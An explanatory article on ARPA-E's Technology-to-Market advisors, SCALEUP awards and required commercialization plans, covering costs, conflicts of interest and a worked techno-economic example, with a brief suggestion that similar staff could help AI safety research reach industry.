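# ARPA-E's Tech-to-Market program and SCALEUP awards, and what they suggest for AI safety research

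## Why an energy research agency took on commercialization staff

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) is a US Department of Energy agency that pays for energy research too risky for companies to fund on their own. Congress created it in 2007 and first funded it in 2009. Since then it has put about $4.2 billion into more than 1,700 projects, an average of about $2.5 million each. Universities, companies and national laboratories do the research, while a small ARPA-E staff in Washington picks the projects, follows them closely and sometimes stops them.

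Part of ARPA-E's staff works on commercialization instead of managing research. This group, called Technology-to-Market (T2M), assigns every project an advisor who helps the team think about customers, costs, intellectual property and its next source of funding. Since about 2020, ARPA-E has also given some past awardees larger awards, called SCALEUP, to help them get beyond a prototype. Commercialization staff have a track record only in energy, but they might also help publicly funded AI safety research, which does little good until the companies that build AI systems adopt its results.

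### How an award runs

The central figure is the program director, a technical expert whom ARPA-E hires for a renewable three-year term. Each ARPA-E "program" consists of one call for proposals on one technical problem and the projects funded under it. According to *Overview of ARPA-E*, part of a review by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, new programs arise almost solely from ideas that candidates for program director pitch in their job interviews. Once hired, the director spends months looking for work that nobody else is funding or that is just beyond what is technically possible. The other program directors then look for flaws in the idea. If it holds up and the head of the agency agrees, ARPA-E publishes the call for proposals.

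ARPA-E's funding calls include numerical targets. In a 2014 call on solar arrays, the agency asked for modules that would harvest more than 30 percent of incoming solar energy and cost less than $125 per square meter to produce. Setting such a cost ceiling takes a techno-economic analysis, which calculates what a technology would cost and earn at scale. Researchers can then work back from the ceiling to the performance the hardware needs.

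Applicants first send a concept paper of five to seven pages, and ARPA-E encourages some of them to submit a full application. Outside experts score the full applications, and applicants can respond to the reviews before ARPA-E decides. The scores do not bind the agency. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) analyzed 10,227 concept papers and found that about 5 percent of applicants got through both stages. Reviewers gave winning applications an average of 3.7 out of 5 and losing ones 3.3, and ARPA-E often picked projects from well down the ranking. Much of the selection therefore depends on the program directors' judgment.

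The winners negotiate terms with ARPA-E for about 90 days. The important terms are the milestones, which are dated, measurable results. The team and program director start from the hoped-for end product and work backward to a series of yes-or-no decision points, the first usually early in the second year. Teams tend to propose milestones they are confident of reaching, and ARPA-E pushes for harder ones. If a team misses one, the agency can redirect the work, put it on hold or end it. By May 2015, ARPA-E had funded roughly 400 projects and ended 21 of them early for missing milestones.

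A typical development project runs for 36 months and costs $2 million to $10 million. Smaller projects, which cost under $1 million and run for 6 to 18 months, only have to prove or disprove a concept. ARPA-E sets aside the whole sum at the start because Congress might not fund the agency the next year. The awardee must also pay part of the project's cost, called the cost share. This is normally at least 20 percent, but the minimum is 10 percent for small businesses and 5 percent for universities and nonprofits. One argument for the rule is that it brings in partners who can take a product to market. The National Academies also heard that it keeps some national laboratories and small companies from taking part.

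### A working prototype and no buyer

Engineers grade a technology's maturity by technology readiness level (TRL), a nine-step scale that runs from a basic principle to proven operation. In ARPA-E's early rounds, teams mostly rated their projects at levels 2 to 4 when they applied. Level 4 is still laboratory work, and the usual goal of an award is a laboratory-scale prototype. So a project can meet every milestone and still be far from anything a power company could install.

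At that point the team needs follow-on funding, meaning money that a project or its company receives from other sources after its ARPA-E award begins. ARPA-E may extend its own support a little while the team looks for this money, but its model depends on someone else taking over. Other Energy Department offices often support a technology through many more stages of development.

In *Technology and Future Energy Systems*, Williams (2017), a former director of ARPA-E, identified three stages at which technologies tend to fail for lack of money: the research prototype, scale-up and manufacture, and full-scale production. An ordinary ARPA-E award helps with the research prototype. The later stages cost more, and they are especially hard in energy because existing plants and equipment last for decades and new ones need a lot of capital before anybody trusts them. The National Academies thought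 it unreasonable to expect any technology to go from concept to market within a three-year project.

ARPA-E took its term-limited managers and flat structure from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. DARPA has an easier route from research to use because it sits inside the Department of Defense, which can buy the results. If a DARPA project produces a better radio, the department has a reason to want it and a budget to buy it. The Energy Department does not buy energy technology in this way. ARPA-E's eventual customers include utilities, carmakers and air-conditioner manufacturers, which have their own suppliers and no duty to look at what the agency has funded. According to the National Academies, ARPA-E has the T2M program because its awardees, unlike DARPA's, do not sell mainly into a single procurement system.

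The contrast with DARPA needs some qualification. The military is no longer the main source of demand for many technologies, even those DARPA develops, and DARPA has had its own office to speed projects into military use, so having a customer in the same department evidently did not solve the problem. DARPA's budget was also roughly ten times ARPA-E's when the National Academies compared them, a difference of $2.7 billion a year. That was enough for DARPA to support a family of related technologies for decades, while ARPA-E funds individual projects for a limited time. Commercialization staff can at least partly make up for the lack of a customer, but they can do little about the difference in budget.

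ARPA-E's early leaders tried to find substitute customers. *Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2012), the agency's report to Congress for fiscal year 2011, describes agreements with Duke Energy, a power company with about 4 million customers, and with the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit whose members generate more than 90 percent of US electricity. Duke could try out ARPA-E technologies at its power plants, wind farms or a test substation, and the institute offered two of its laboratories. A third agreement linked the Energy and Defense departments. All three were non-binding. They gave teams places to test a device but committed no one to buying it.

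The military did take up some of ARPA-E's projects. In *Talking Energy Innovation with ARPA-E’s Cheryl Martin, Part 2* (2013), an interview with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, the agency's then deputy director said the Navy had just picked up five air-conditioning projects. She also said ARPA-E had talked to the Navy about hybrid energy storage before holding even a workshop on the subject. She noted that the Department of Defense is the largest single user of energy in the United States, but she did not expect it to take most of what ARPA-E produced. She thought the main demand would have to come from the much larger private sector, so the agency had to work out who makes what in each market, who supplies whom, and where an awardee might fit.

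ARPA-E could not count on the rest of its own department either. The Office of Fossil Energy went on to fund 3 of the 15 projects from a carbon capture program, a respectable share for early-stage research. But a representative of the office told the National Academies that its coordination with ARPA-E had been "poor and partial", with no joint workshops or joint calls for proposals. ARPA-E's relations with the renewable-energy and electricity offices were better, but they also depended mostly on personal contacts.

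### Where the commercialization staff came from

The National Academies proposed the agency in a 2005 report, *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, and later assessed it in 2017. The report recommended a budget of $300 million in the first year, rising to $1 billion. Congress passed the founding law in 2007 but appropriated nothing until 2009, when ARPA-E received $15 million in regular funds and $400 million from that year's economic stimulus. In most of the following years it received less than $300 million.

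From early on, the law required the program directors who ran the research to help awardees find "mechanisms for commercial applications" of successful projects, including partnerships with companies. The U.S. Congress revised the founding law in the *America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010* (2011), and the section of the U.S. Code that governs ARPA-E (title 42, section 16538) came to include a spending minimum. The version with budget authorizations for fiscal years 2011 to 2013 required at least 5 percent of the agency's appropriation to go to "technology transfer and outreach activities", or about $9 million of the roughly $180 million that Congress appropriated for 2011.

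The current text, in PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §16538*, still has the 5 percent minimum, and it caps demonstrations with partners outside government at half of each year's funds. The minimum guarantees some money for getting results out of the laboratory but doesn't specify how to spend it, so ARPA-E could meet it with conferences and brochures. The agency itself decided to hire separate people for this work, even though the older text ties the spending to the responsibilities of program directors.

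ARPA-E decided early to hire commercialization staff. Some of its first employees came from energy start-ups and venture capital. Sanjay Wagle, a member of the founding team, had invested in clean-energy companies at the venture firm VantagePoint. A biography from Woodwell Climate, a research center, describes him as the agency's first associate director for commercialization and credits him with launching "tech to market". Such biographies are generous to their subjects, but ARPA-E (2011) at least confirms the title, listing Wagle under it among the speakers at its summit, which opened on February 28 of that year.

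Martin arrived in August 2011 as deputy director for commercialization and led T2M until March 2015. She had spent more than two decades at the chemicals company Rohm and Haas, first in research and later running businesses, and then worked at the venture firm Kleiner Perkins. Wagle's title shows that ARPA-E had a commercialization official at least five months before Martin arrived, though accounts of T2M often begin with her. The rank of the job changed with her, and ARPA-E has kept a deputy director in charge of commercialization since. In a job notice, ARPA-E's *Technology-to-Market Advisor*, the advisors report to a deputy director for commercial development.

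It is less clear when the first advisors below that level started work. The National Academies date the T2M program only to "around 2011", without saying who joined when. Some advisory work may have begun in 2010, but the strongest evidence for that is Wagle's role. By the time of the 2017 assessment, ARPA-E had 13 T2M advisors, nearly as many as the 16 program directors who designed and ran its research programs.

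The agency also had to decide what these staff should achieve. In a fact sheet from the middle of Martin's tenure, ARPA-E (2013) listed its measures of a technology's movement to market: partnerships with other government agencies, a license or acquisition by an established firm, a spin-off company, private funding, or growth in an existing business. Most of these happen well before a product reaches ordinary users, which is reasonable for an agency whose projects start in the laboratory. However, a technology could meet several of them and never come into regular use.

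### Advice, money or selection

People came to quote the amount of private funding that ARPA-E projects had raised. In its report for fiscal year 2010, the agency announced that six projects, which had received a combined $23.6 million from it, had drawn more than $100 million in outside private capital in a little over a year. The agency had a portfolio of about 120 projects and chose to highlight the ones that had raised money. Later counts were broader. ITIF's *ARPA-E* (2017) reports that by February 2017, 580 project teams had received about $1.5 billion, formed 56 companies and raised more than $1.8 billion in private follow-on funding.

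When a company funded by ARPA-E closes an investment round, it is hard to tell what made the difference. Its T2M advisor may have helped by introducing the investor or by talking the founders out of a market that did not exist. The award may have mattered more, because without it the company would have had no prototype to show. It is also possible that neither mattered very much, since ARPA-E accepts only about one applicant in twenty, and a team good enough to be selected might have found an investor anyway.

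Anyone thinking of copying the arrangement needs to know why ARPA-E's projects succeeded. If it was the advice, a funder can get most of the benefit by hiring a dozen people with business experience. If it was the money, those salaries would be better spent on larger awards. If ARPA-E is mainly good at choosing projects, the program directors are the part to copy.

The follow-on funding totals can't show whether T2M's advice helped, because every dollar went to a team that ARPA-E had both selected and funded. The 2017 committee analyzed the program directors quantitatively but could not do the same for the T2M staff, who were too few and too new. It reported that ARPA-E itself regarded T2M as "an ongoing experiment". Isolating the effect of the advice would require a comparison with teams that got the money but no advisor, and there are very few of those because ARPA-E assigns an advisor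 to every project.

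## The advisors: who they are and what they do

ARPA-E hires its T2M advisors for terms of at least three years. Most trained as engineers or scientists and later moved into business. They bring commercial experience and contacts to a project, but the program director and the team make nearly all the decisions.

In its general vacancy notice, ARPA-E asks for 5 to 30 years of work experience that combines technology or research with business. Candidates need US citizenship, a technical degree and a graduate degree, preferably a PhD or an MBA. The agency favors people who have worked in the energy industry and have managed the commercialization of a technology. It counts start-up experience as a plus. Pay depends on experience and is capped at Level II of the Executive Schedule, the federal pay scale for senior appointed officials. Program directors have the same cap.

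Advisors do most of what a small company would want from a business partner. They help teams find out who their customers are and what those customers need (known as customer discovery). They also advise on intellectual property and supply chains, carry out techno-economic analyses, and introduce teams to companies, investors and other government agencies. They visit project sites with the program directors. Advisors have usually spent two weeks of each month in Washington and two on the road.

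The advisors have quite different backgrounds. Rakesh Radhakrishnan joined in 2019. He had previously managed energy research at United Technologies, worked as a strategy consultant and developed business for the oil company Saudi Aramco, according to CERAWeek's *Rakesh Radhakrishnan*, a speaker profile from an energy-industry conference. Heather Jackson, who works on fusion, came from start-ups and the electric power industry, according to TechConnect's *Heather Jackson*. Cayle Bradley spent more than 20 years with the Department of Defense, 11 of them in Navy uniform. TechConnect's *Cayle Bradley* describes his role as coordinating across the government to move technologies into use. He used to manage energy requirements on the Navy's staff, which is useful experience because the Navy is one of the few government buyers ARPA-E has found.

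### One advisor, from program design to hand-off

An advisor can start work on a program before it has any projects. While the program director looks for a problem worth funding, the advisor can study the market and do the techno-economic analysis behind the program's cost targets. Advisors may have the most influence at this stage, since a cost ceiling in a call for proposals shapes the work of every team that wins an award. But the program director chooses the problem and leads the writing of the call.

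The advisors' notice lists no role in choosing ordinary projects. According to ARPA-E's vacancy notice *Program Director*, the program director manages the evaluation of proposals and recommends winners to the head of the agency, who makes the final decision. For SCALEUP, however, an advisor recommends which applicants to fund and negotiates their agreements. The agency's notice for that job, *Technology-to-Market Advisor, Seeding Critical Advances for Leading Energy technologies with Untapped Potential*, asks for at least 15 years' experience.

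After selection, the program director negotiates the technical milestones. The advisor works with the team on commercial ones, which may include attracting further investment. The National Academies warned that investment milestones could burden teams whose technologies are at an early stage, because they would have to seek investors before knowing whether the technology worked.

The team also has to name one of its members as T2M lead. Radhakrishnan and Ridley (2023), in *ARPA-E Technology-to-Market Overview*, a set of slides for project teams, ask for someone with training or experience in entrepreneurship, business or licensing. The lead should also know the technology well and attend every project review. The lead is responsible for completing and carrying out the team's T2M plan, while ARPA-E's staff provide coaching, market studies, techno-economic analysis and introductions.

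Radhakrishnan and Ridley regard the first six months as critical. They tell teams to ask potential customers about their problems right away and leave selling for later. If a team learns that customers care more about reliability than efficiency, for example, or that a regulation rules out a material, it should revise its technical requirements and go back to customers with the new design. The first customers may also be in a different market from the one the team had in mind. For algae fuels, the slides suggest nutritional supplements and pharmaceuticals as early markets, with commodity fuels as a possible later one.

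Every quarter the team reports on its progress and meets the program director, who rates the project green, yellow or red. In 2015 ARPA-E added a measure of commercial progress to these reviews. The advisor presumably influences that measure, but the National Academies describe the ratings as the program director's. Only the program director can recommend that the head of the agency end a failing project, so an advisor who concludes that nobody will buy the product has to convince the program director.

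Awardees make their own intellectual property decisions. According to the Energy Department Inspector General's audit *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2026), an awardee has up to two years after disclosing an invention to decide whether to keep ownership of it. An awardee that keeps ownership must report annually for at least ten years on how it is using the invention. ARPA-E also requires awardees to make any resulting products substantially in the United States, unless they get a waiver. An advisor can point this out before a team signs with a manufacturer whose factories are all abroad.

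Near the end of the award, the advisor helps the team find someone to pay for the next stage. Advisors learn of some funding opportunities from other Energy Department offices, but the National Academies found that most of their leads came from their own contacts with private funders. An advisor can get a team a meeting with an investor or a Navy office but can't commit either to anything. The team decides whose money to take and on what terms.

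In a 2013 strategy report, ARPA-E described its program directors and advisors as the core of its model, but program directors have much more formal power. On an ordinary project, the program director or the team can overrule or ignore any decision an advisor makes, so the advisor's job depends heavily on whether they find the advisor worth listening to.

### How many projects each advisor has, and what that costs

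The best figures for workload are about ten years old. By the end of 2015, ARPA-E had started 471 projects and 234 had finished, leaving about 237 active. If all 13 T2M staff at the time advised projects and split them evenly, each had about 18.

The number of projects has grown since. In early 2024, ARPA-E's *The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy Overview* reported more than 300 active projects. With 13 advisors, each would have had at least 23. ARPA-E would have needed about 17 advisors to keep the load at 18 projects each, and it may well have hired enough to do so.

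An advisor who works 46 weeks a year has about two and a half weeks for each project with 18 projects, and two weeks with 23. The actual time is less, because the job also includes designing new programs, running workshops and representing the agency. An advisor can review a cost model and make some introductions in that time, but can't run a team's commercial work, which is one reason the team needs its own T2M lead.

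The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification*, its budget request, can be used to estimate the cost per project. In fiscal year 2025, ARPA-E had $14.85 million for salaries and benefits and 54 employees on its own payroll, or $275,000 per employee. (It had another 13 staff on loan from universities, laboratories and nonprofits. If the salary line pays for them too, the average falls to about $222,000.) The travel budget was $1.45 million. If only advisors and program directors travel, and there are still 29 of them in total, as in 2017, travel adds $50,000 each, which brings the total to $325,000 a year per advisor.

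This leaves out office space, computing and the contractors who support ARPA-E's staff. Dividing the whole $40 million running budget among all 67 staff gives a more cautious estimate of about $597,000 each. The table uses both figures and assumes that an advisor has 18 projects, each lasting three years, with an average award of $2.5 million.

| | Salary, benefits and travel | Equal share of all running costs |
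|---|---|---|
| Cost of one advisor per year | $325,000 | $597,000 |
| Cost per project per year | $18,000 | $33,000 |
| Cost per project over three years | $54,000 | $100,000 |
| Share of the average award | about 2% | about 4% |

At 23 projects per advisor, the three-year cost falls to between $42,000 and $78,000. These figures exclude the team's own time. The estimate combines recent salaries with an old staff count, so it is only a rough guide to the cost.

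Still, it helps with the choice between advice and money. If ARPA-E gave the teams all the money it spends on advisors, the average award would rise by only 2 to 4 percent. Another $54,000, or even $100,000, would save few of the projects that fail for lack of money. Advice could be worth its cost even if it substantially helped only a small share of projects, as long as it didn't waste too much of the other teams' time.

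The advisors also account for only part of what ARPA-E must spend on getting technology into use. The legal minimum of 5 percent for technology transfer and outreach would be $23 million of the agency's $460 million budget for 2025. Thirteen advisors at $325,000 each cost about $4.2 million.

### Where the arrangement can break

Advisors could become overloaded even if ARPA-E's budget shrinks. For fiscal year 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut project funding from $420 million to $160 million and staff from 67 to 58. Existing projects, whose money is already set aside, would continue while the staff shrank. Two other parts of the request would help, though they wouldn't replace an experienced advisor's time. The department asked to raise travel funding from $1.45 million to $2 million and planned more site visits by advisors and program directors. It also kept the budget for support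 contractors at $17.1 million.

Site visits are a useful sign of how closely ARPA-E follows its projects. Its policy called for program directors to make at least two site visits a year, but when the DOE Office of Inspector General examined 20 awards, it found no documented visits for nine of them. ARPA-E confirmed that seven had received no visit and said staff had visited the other two but could not produce records. Its reasons for the missed visits included pandemic travel restrictions and the 2019 government shutdown. After travel resumed, it treated some software and purely computational projects as low priorities for visits. The auditors chose the 20 awards by judgment, so the proportion may not hold for the whole portfolio. They also did not examine advisors' visits separately. In response, ARPA-E changed its policy to specify which projects should get visits first, when a virtual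 meeting may be better and what staff must document.

The short terms also mean that advisors leave with what they learned from three or more years of conversations with customers and investors, and a project that starts late in an advisor's term will have to change advisors. The auditors raised a similar concern about program directors and technical support staff, who serve three to five years. Manufacturing often starts years after an award ends, and by then the people who knew the project may have left.

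The National Academies found that 70 percent of the projects they analyzed changed program directors at least once, and they found no sign that the changes hurt the projects. Projects with a change were more likely to file a patent application, after adjusting for the type of organization, the size of the award and the planned length. Nobody did the same analysis for advisors, and I would not assume the result carries over.

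 A new program director can read the milestones and test results, but an investor's trust in a particular advisor is harder to hand over.

ARPA-E can limit the loss in a few ways. It can extend an advisor's term if both sides agree, and Radhakrishnan was still there in October 2023, four years after he joined. Support contractors, who don't have the same terms, help with the handover between program directors. Some former advisors can also still be reached. Mary Yamada, for example, moved to the Energy Department's Office of Technology Commercialization, and the department's page *Mary Yamada* lists her as director of innovative partnerships. T2M's leadership has also changed. In December 2020, James Zahler, an associate director, oversaw all of it, and by early 2024 two people had served as acting deputy director for commercialization.

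Advisors may also know too little about a team's industry. ARPA-E tries to prevent this by hiring for particular sectors. In December 2021 it advertised for an advisor with experience in marine technologies, and Christian Vandervort, a former General Electric executive, advises many of its advanced-fuel projects, according to Latitude Media's *Can ARPA-E survive a second Trump term*. But ARPA-E has only a dozen or so advisors for the whole of energy, so most have to cover several fields. Radhakrishnan's profile lists distributed generation, additive manufacturing, carbon-neutral aviation, data center efficiency and artificial intelligence, and hardly anyone has sold products in all five. Such an advisor can still teach a university team how to interview customers, but will have less to offer a company that already knows its market. Companies with marketing experience told the National Academies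 that T2M had added little to their projects.

Conflicts of interest are harder to detect. Advisors know which projects are doing well before most investors do, and they choose whom to introduce to whom. An advisor might favor a former employer, or a venture firm that could offer a job when their term ends. The agency has good reason to hire the people best able to make introductions, but they often have such ties, so it needs safeguards. For example, Jonathan Glass, acting deputy director for commercialization in early 2024, had been a managing director at GE Equity and then worked at National Grid Partners, the venture arm of a utility.

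ARPA-E requires advisors to pass a background check and file financial disclosures, in addition to following the ethics rules for federal employees. The disclosures can reveal that an advisor owns shares in a company, but they are less useful for detecting that the advisor hopes to work there. Advisors on ordinary projects also can't award money to a friend's company, which offers some protection. SCALEUP advisors have more opportunity to do harm because they recommend which applicants to fund, but their vacancy notice has the same disclosure requirement.

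The National Academies faced a similar problem when they appointed the committee for their second evaluation of ARPA-E. One member was a senior technical partner at a firm that invests in clean-energy companies, some of them funded by ARPA-E. The Academies wanted someone with current experience of turning laboratory research into companies and could not find an equally qualified person without a conflict, so they appointed him and published their reasons. ARPA-E could likewise publish its advisors' investor ties, or at least disclose those ties to a team before making an introduction.

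### Program directors with little start-up experience

The second evaluation came out in August 2026. The Academies' announcement, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026), reports that many program directors had held leadership positions before joining, but a large majority had never worked at a start-up. Over time, ARPA-E had hired more late-career people and more people from national laboratories, and fewer whose experience was only in industry. In the 2017 assessment, 34 percent of the 32 program directors had worked only in industry, 28 percent had worked only in academia and 38 percent had mixed careers. The committee recommended that ARPA-E actively recruit people with a range of expertise and at different career stages.

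The committee had also heard from the advisors. The National Academies' *Evaluation of ARPA-E's Mission and Goals* (2025) is the agenda for an online session on September 5, 2025. It lists Bradley, Apoorv Agarwal and David Nye as speakers and allows 85 minutes for their presentation and questions, but it does not include their remarks. Lowry's announcement contains no finding about advisors.

The finding about program directors still matters for advisors, because many ARPA-E teams are start-ups or will become one. If the program director has never worked at a start-up, the advisor may be the only person at ARPA-E on that project who has had to raise money or win a first customer. The advisor may not have done so either, because ARPA-E doesn't require start-up experience for either role. When the two disagree about whether a product has a market, the program director decides.

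ARPA-E could give its advisors more formal influence without replacing its scientists with entrepreneurs. A program director's main job is to judge whether a difficult technology could work, and someone with a long career at a national laboratory may be very good at that. ARPA-E could, for example, require the advisors' written opinion on cost targets before a call goes out and on the market before a project passes a major milestone. The program director could still overrule them but would have to answer their objections. Requiring these opinions would also reduce a risk that the National Academies identified in 2017, that T2M staff and program directors could become isolated from each other.

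## The market-transition plan each team must write

Every ARPA-E team has to write a T2M plan, which explains how its technology would reach users and lists the steps the team will take. Writing it makes researchers ask who would buy the technology, and at what price, while they can still change the design.

In undated slides on negotiating awards, ARPA-E divides the plan into six parts: technology, market, manufacturing, team, intellectual property and funding. For the first three, ARPA-E asks whether the team can demonstrate the technology, whether anyone will value it enough to adopt it, and whether a manufacturer can produce it cost-effectively at scale. A team doesn't need the answers at the start, but it must list the activities that would produce them.

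### When each part is due

ARPA-E aims to finalize each award within 100 days of selecting the team. In its sample schedule, the technical milestones are final by day 30 and a draft Tech-to-Market (T2M) plan is due on day 75. Because the negotiation schedule is so tight, the agency expects the draft to take the lead researcher only two or three hours. According to guidance copied by Granted AI, a grant-search website, the agency must approve this draft. The team's T2M lead completes the final version after the project starts.

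| When | What the team owes |
|---|---|
| With the full application | A plan for manufacturing in the United States |
| Day 30 after selection | Final technical milestones |
| Day 75 | Draft T2M plan |
| Six weeks after the award | Intellectual property and data management plan |
| Every quarter | Progress on milestones, inventions and contacts with industry |
| During the project | Final T2M plan |

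These deadlines come in an awkward order, because a team commits to its technical milestones 45 days before it has to write down who might want the product. Kizilyalli (2022), then ARPA-E's associate director for technology, said the agency negotiates technical and market milestones up front, and a careful program director could do that despite the schedule. Many teams also get cost targets from the call for proposals, and an advisor may have helped set those targets. But the targets apply to a whole market, and a team's first customer may want something else.

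The team therefore has to use the first six months of the award to turn the draft into a plan based on evidence. Radhakrishnan and Ridley call this period critical in their October 2023 kickoff slides. A team that waits until its prototype works will have spent much of its budget on a design that no customer has commented on.

### Customers, competitors and a way to make money

Radhakrishnan and Ridley show how lithium-ion batteries moved from one market to the next. Customers in the first market needed cells that lasted a long time and held a lot of energy. Customers in the next also needed them to be rechargeable, and those in the market that lithium-ion finally disrupted needed all of this at a low cost. A team should look for a first market where customers will pay for what its technology already does well, even if that market is small.

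The team checks that choice by interviewing customers. In a useful plan, the team states how many people it will interview, in what jobs and by what date. The jobs matter because the people who use a product and the people who approve its purchase often want different things. In a data center, for example, an engineer may worry about leaks while a finance manager asks how soon the equipment will pay for itself. Interviewees also tend to be polite about new inventions, so the team learns more by asking what they pay now and what would stop them from switching.

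The plan also has to deal with competing products. In *Grid Reliability with Automatic Damping and Inertia for Electrical Networks and Transmission* (2025), a funding notice for small businesses, ARPA-E expects applicants to offer something cost-effective compared with what is already on the market. Researchers can easily pick too weak a competitor, because existing products keep improving. A device that beats today's best product may lose to the one on sale five years later, when the new device is ready.

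A business-model hypothesis is the team's guess about who will pay, for what, and how the team or its partners will make money. Radhakrishnan and Ridley include one in their slides. The inventors of a new server cooler could sell it to data-center operators, license the design to a server manufacturer, or install it at their own expense and charge a monthly fee. Each choice requires different partners and amounts of capital. The monthly fee might attract cautious customers, but the inventors would have to raise the money to buy the equipment. Calling it a hypothesis reminds the team to test it, usually in the same interviews.

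The manufacturing part covers who would make the product and from what. In the 2025 notice, ARPA-E encourages teams to work with existing manufacturers to line up suppliers, future sales and servicing. It also requires each project in that program to have an advisory board that can suggest ways to test the technology during the award. A utility engineer on the board can point out a problem the team would otherwise discover only when trying to make its first sale.

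Teams commit to US manufacturing early, because the full application includes a plan for it. Few teams know at that stage what production will cost. To get a waiver later, an awardee must show that domestic manufacturing isn't feasible and that the US economy would benefit in some other way.

The team needs to settle who owns its intellectual property before anyone invests. An awardee that wants to keep an invention must file a patent application. The government gets a free license to use the invention and keeps "march-in rights", which allow it to have the invention licensed to others if the awardee fails to bring it into use. The separate intellectual property and data management plan covers joint inventions, licensing, data sharing and disputes. According to project-management slides by ARPA-E (2023), teams with several members need both halves of this plan, while single-member teams need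 only the data half.

Teams also need to protect their data, because a competitor could learn a lot from their test results and customer lists. A team can ask ARPA-E to keep eligible project data out of public view for five years. ARPA-E says it has consistently withheld commercially sensitive information when the public requests documents, though it advises teams to mark such material clearly.

The last part of the plan covers where the team will get money next. In an older presentation, ARPA-E highlighted month 37, the first month after a typical three-year award ends, and told researchers that "publishing is great, but we’re here to move a market". It presented industry and other government research programs as the two places a project could go next. Either can take many months to approve funding, so a team that starts applying in month 34 will probably have to lay people off while it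 waits.

### What a buyer would pay: a worked example

The techno-economic analysis connects the market research to the laboratory work. *Techno-Economic Analysis at ARPA-E* (Monteiro, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidance slides by ARPA-E staff, distinguishes three levels of detail. A screening analysis at the proposal stage compares the technology with an existing alternative and estimates its cost at scale. During the project, the team expands this into a detailed cost analysis with projected revenue and a break-even point. The third level adds a full financial model and supports decisions about large investments, usually after the ARPA-E award.

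A screening analysis should identify the minimum performance at which the technology makes economic sense. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and not from a real ARPA-E project.

A team has designed a new cooler for a data center with 100 kW of servers. The existing cooling system uses 0.30 kW of electricity per kW of servers, and the new one would use 0.05 kW. That would save 0.25 kW per kW of servers, or 25 kW in total. If the servers run at full power all year (8,760 hours), the cooler would save 219,000 kWh, worth $17,520 at $0.08 per kWh.

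Suppose the buyer wants to recover any extra cost within three years. The savings over that time come to $52,560, so the buyer will pay at most about $525 more per kW of servers than for the existing system. In general:

*highest extra price per kW = power saved per kW × hours per year × electricity price × payback period in years*

This is the limit on the price the customer pays, including installation. If the manufacturer and installer together need 30 percent of the extra price to cover their overheads and profit, the cooler can cost only about $368 more per kW to make. The team can divide that sum among the pumps, heat exchangers and other parts, and reject materials that would exceed the budget.

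Monteiro and colleagues suggest setting upper and lower bounds on uncertain numbers to see which ones matter. In the table, one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Highest extra price per kW |
|---|---|
| Original example | $525 |
| Electricity costs $0.12 per kWh | $788 |
| Electricity costs $0.06 per kWh | $394 |
| Buyer wants payback in two years | $350 |
| Servers average 60 percent of full power | $315 |
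| Best competing cooler uses 0.15 kW per kW | $210 |

The choice of competitor makes the largest difference in this table, and testing in the team's own laboratory would not reveal it. The new cooler looks like a bargain against the old system, but it is worth less than half as much against a competitor that already uses 0.15 kW per kW.

The team can also run the calculation in reverse. If its cost model shows that the new cooler will sell for $400 more per kW, the cooler must save at least 0.19 kW per kW to pay for itself in three years. That means it can use at most 0.11 kW per kW, a limit it comfortably meets if it reaches 0.05. But if interviews show that operators insist on a two-year payback, the limit drops to about 0.015 kW per kW, and even a cooler that works as designed would miss it. The team would then need to make the cooler cheaper or find customers with more expensive electricity,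 and it would be much better to learn this in month 4 than in month 30.

ARPA-E has used a competitor's price in this way on real projects. A 2017 National Academies case study describes a program to develop semiconductors that waste less power than silicon. The program's target of less than $0.10 per ampere of current was based on the price of existing devices. Completing a T2M plan was one of the program's four main tasks, alongside making the material and testing devices.

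According to Monteiro and colleagues, manufacturers' quotes are the most accurate source of cost data, but manufacturers rarely reply to anyone who doesn't look like a serious customer about to place an order. Monteiro and colleagues advise requesting quotes only for the most expensive parts and using published cost indexes or academic papers for the rest. For an early analysis, an estimate of the right order of magnitude is often enough.

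### How the plan becomes enforceable

A plan has little force until someone turns it into milestones. For the cooler, the team and ARPA-E might agree on three: interviews with 15 data-center operators by month 6, a prototype by month 12 that cools a 10 kW rack of servers using no more than 1.1 kW, and supplier quotes for the three most expensive parts by month 15. The prototype test would be a natural "go/no-go" milestone, which decides whether the project continues.

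Under the 2025 grid notice, program directors and awardees set measurable milestones and deliverables for every quarter, and ARPA-E's grants officer determines whether a team has missed one. After a miss, renegotiating the objectives or schedule would often be more sensible than ending the award. For example, a cooler that reached 0.15 kW per kW would miss its target but still be worth up to $315 extra per kW to the original buyer, and the team might be able to make a cheaper version.

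The notice is less explicit about commercial work. ARPA-E expects teams to keep developing their T2M strategy throughout the project, but the penalties apply to go/no-go milestones and to technical milestones and deliverables. So a team that puts off its customer interviews risks its award only if ARPA-E has included them in one of those milestones or deliverables. Otherwise the advisor and program director have to rely on persuasion and quarterly reviews. For those reviews, ARPA-E (2024) told teams in a program on burying power lines to report inventions and industry contacts as well as spending and technical progress.

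*The Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2011), a DOE Office of Inspector General audit of ARPA-E's early awards, found that the agency had no written procedures for verifying go/no-go milestones, deciding whether to end a project, or determining who could make that decision. About 30 percent of the awards had already been running for a year or more. The auditors wanted written rules partly because program directors serve short terms and a successor might apply a different standard. ARPA-E said it had since written a policy on ending awards, which was under review.

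### What different teams can plan for

A university team can plan customer interviews, a patent application and a cost model, but it can't promise that anyone will build a factory. It usually reaches the market by licensing its patent to a company or starting a company of its own. Both routes depend on people outside the research group, such as the university's licensing office. The student who knows the technology best may graduate before the award ends. The patent terms also limit which partners the team can choose, because a company that wants exclusive US rights must agree to manufacture substantially in the United States.

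National laboratories have a similar problem. They have excellent equipment for testing a design, and they can license the design to a company or work on it with one, but they don't sell commercial products. A laboratory's plan should therefore name possible industrial partners early and specify which test results would persuade them to take over. A promise to "seek commercial partners" in the final year is too vague to act on.

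Start-ups can make more of their own decisions, but their plans have to cover the company's survival as well as the technology. A start-up with six months of cash may need a quick sale in a minor market even if a slower route would eventually save more energy. An established manufacturer already has customers, factories and a sales force. Its main obstacle may be internal, because the research group needs another division to adopt the product, and that division may prefer to improve the one it already sells.

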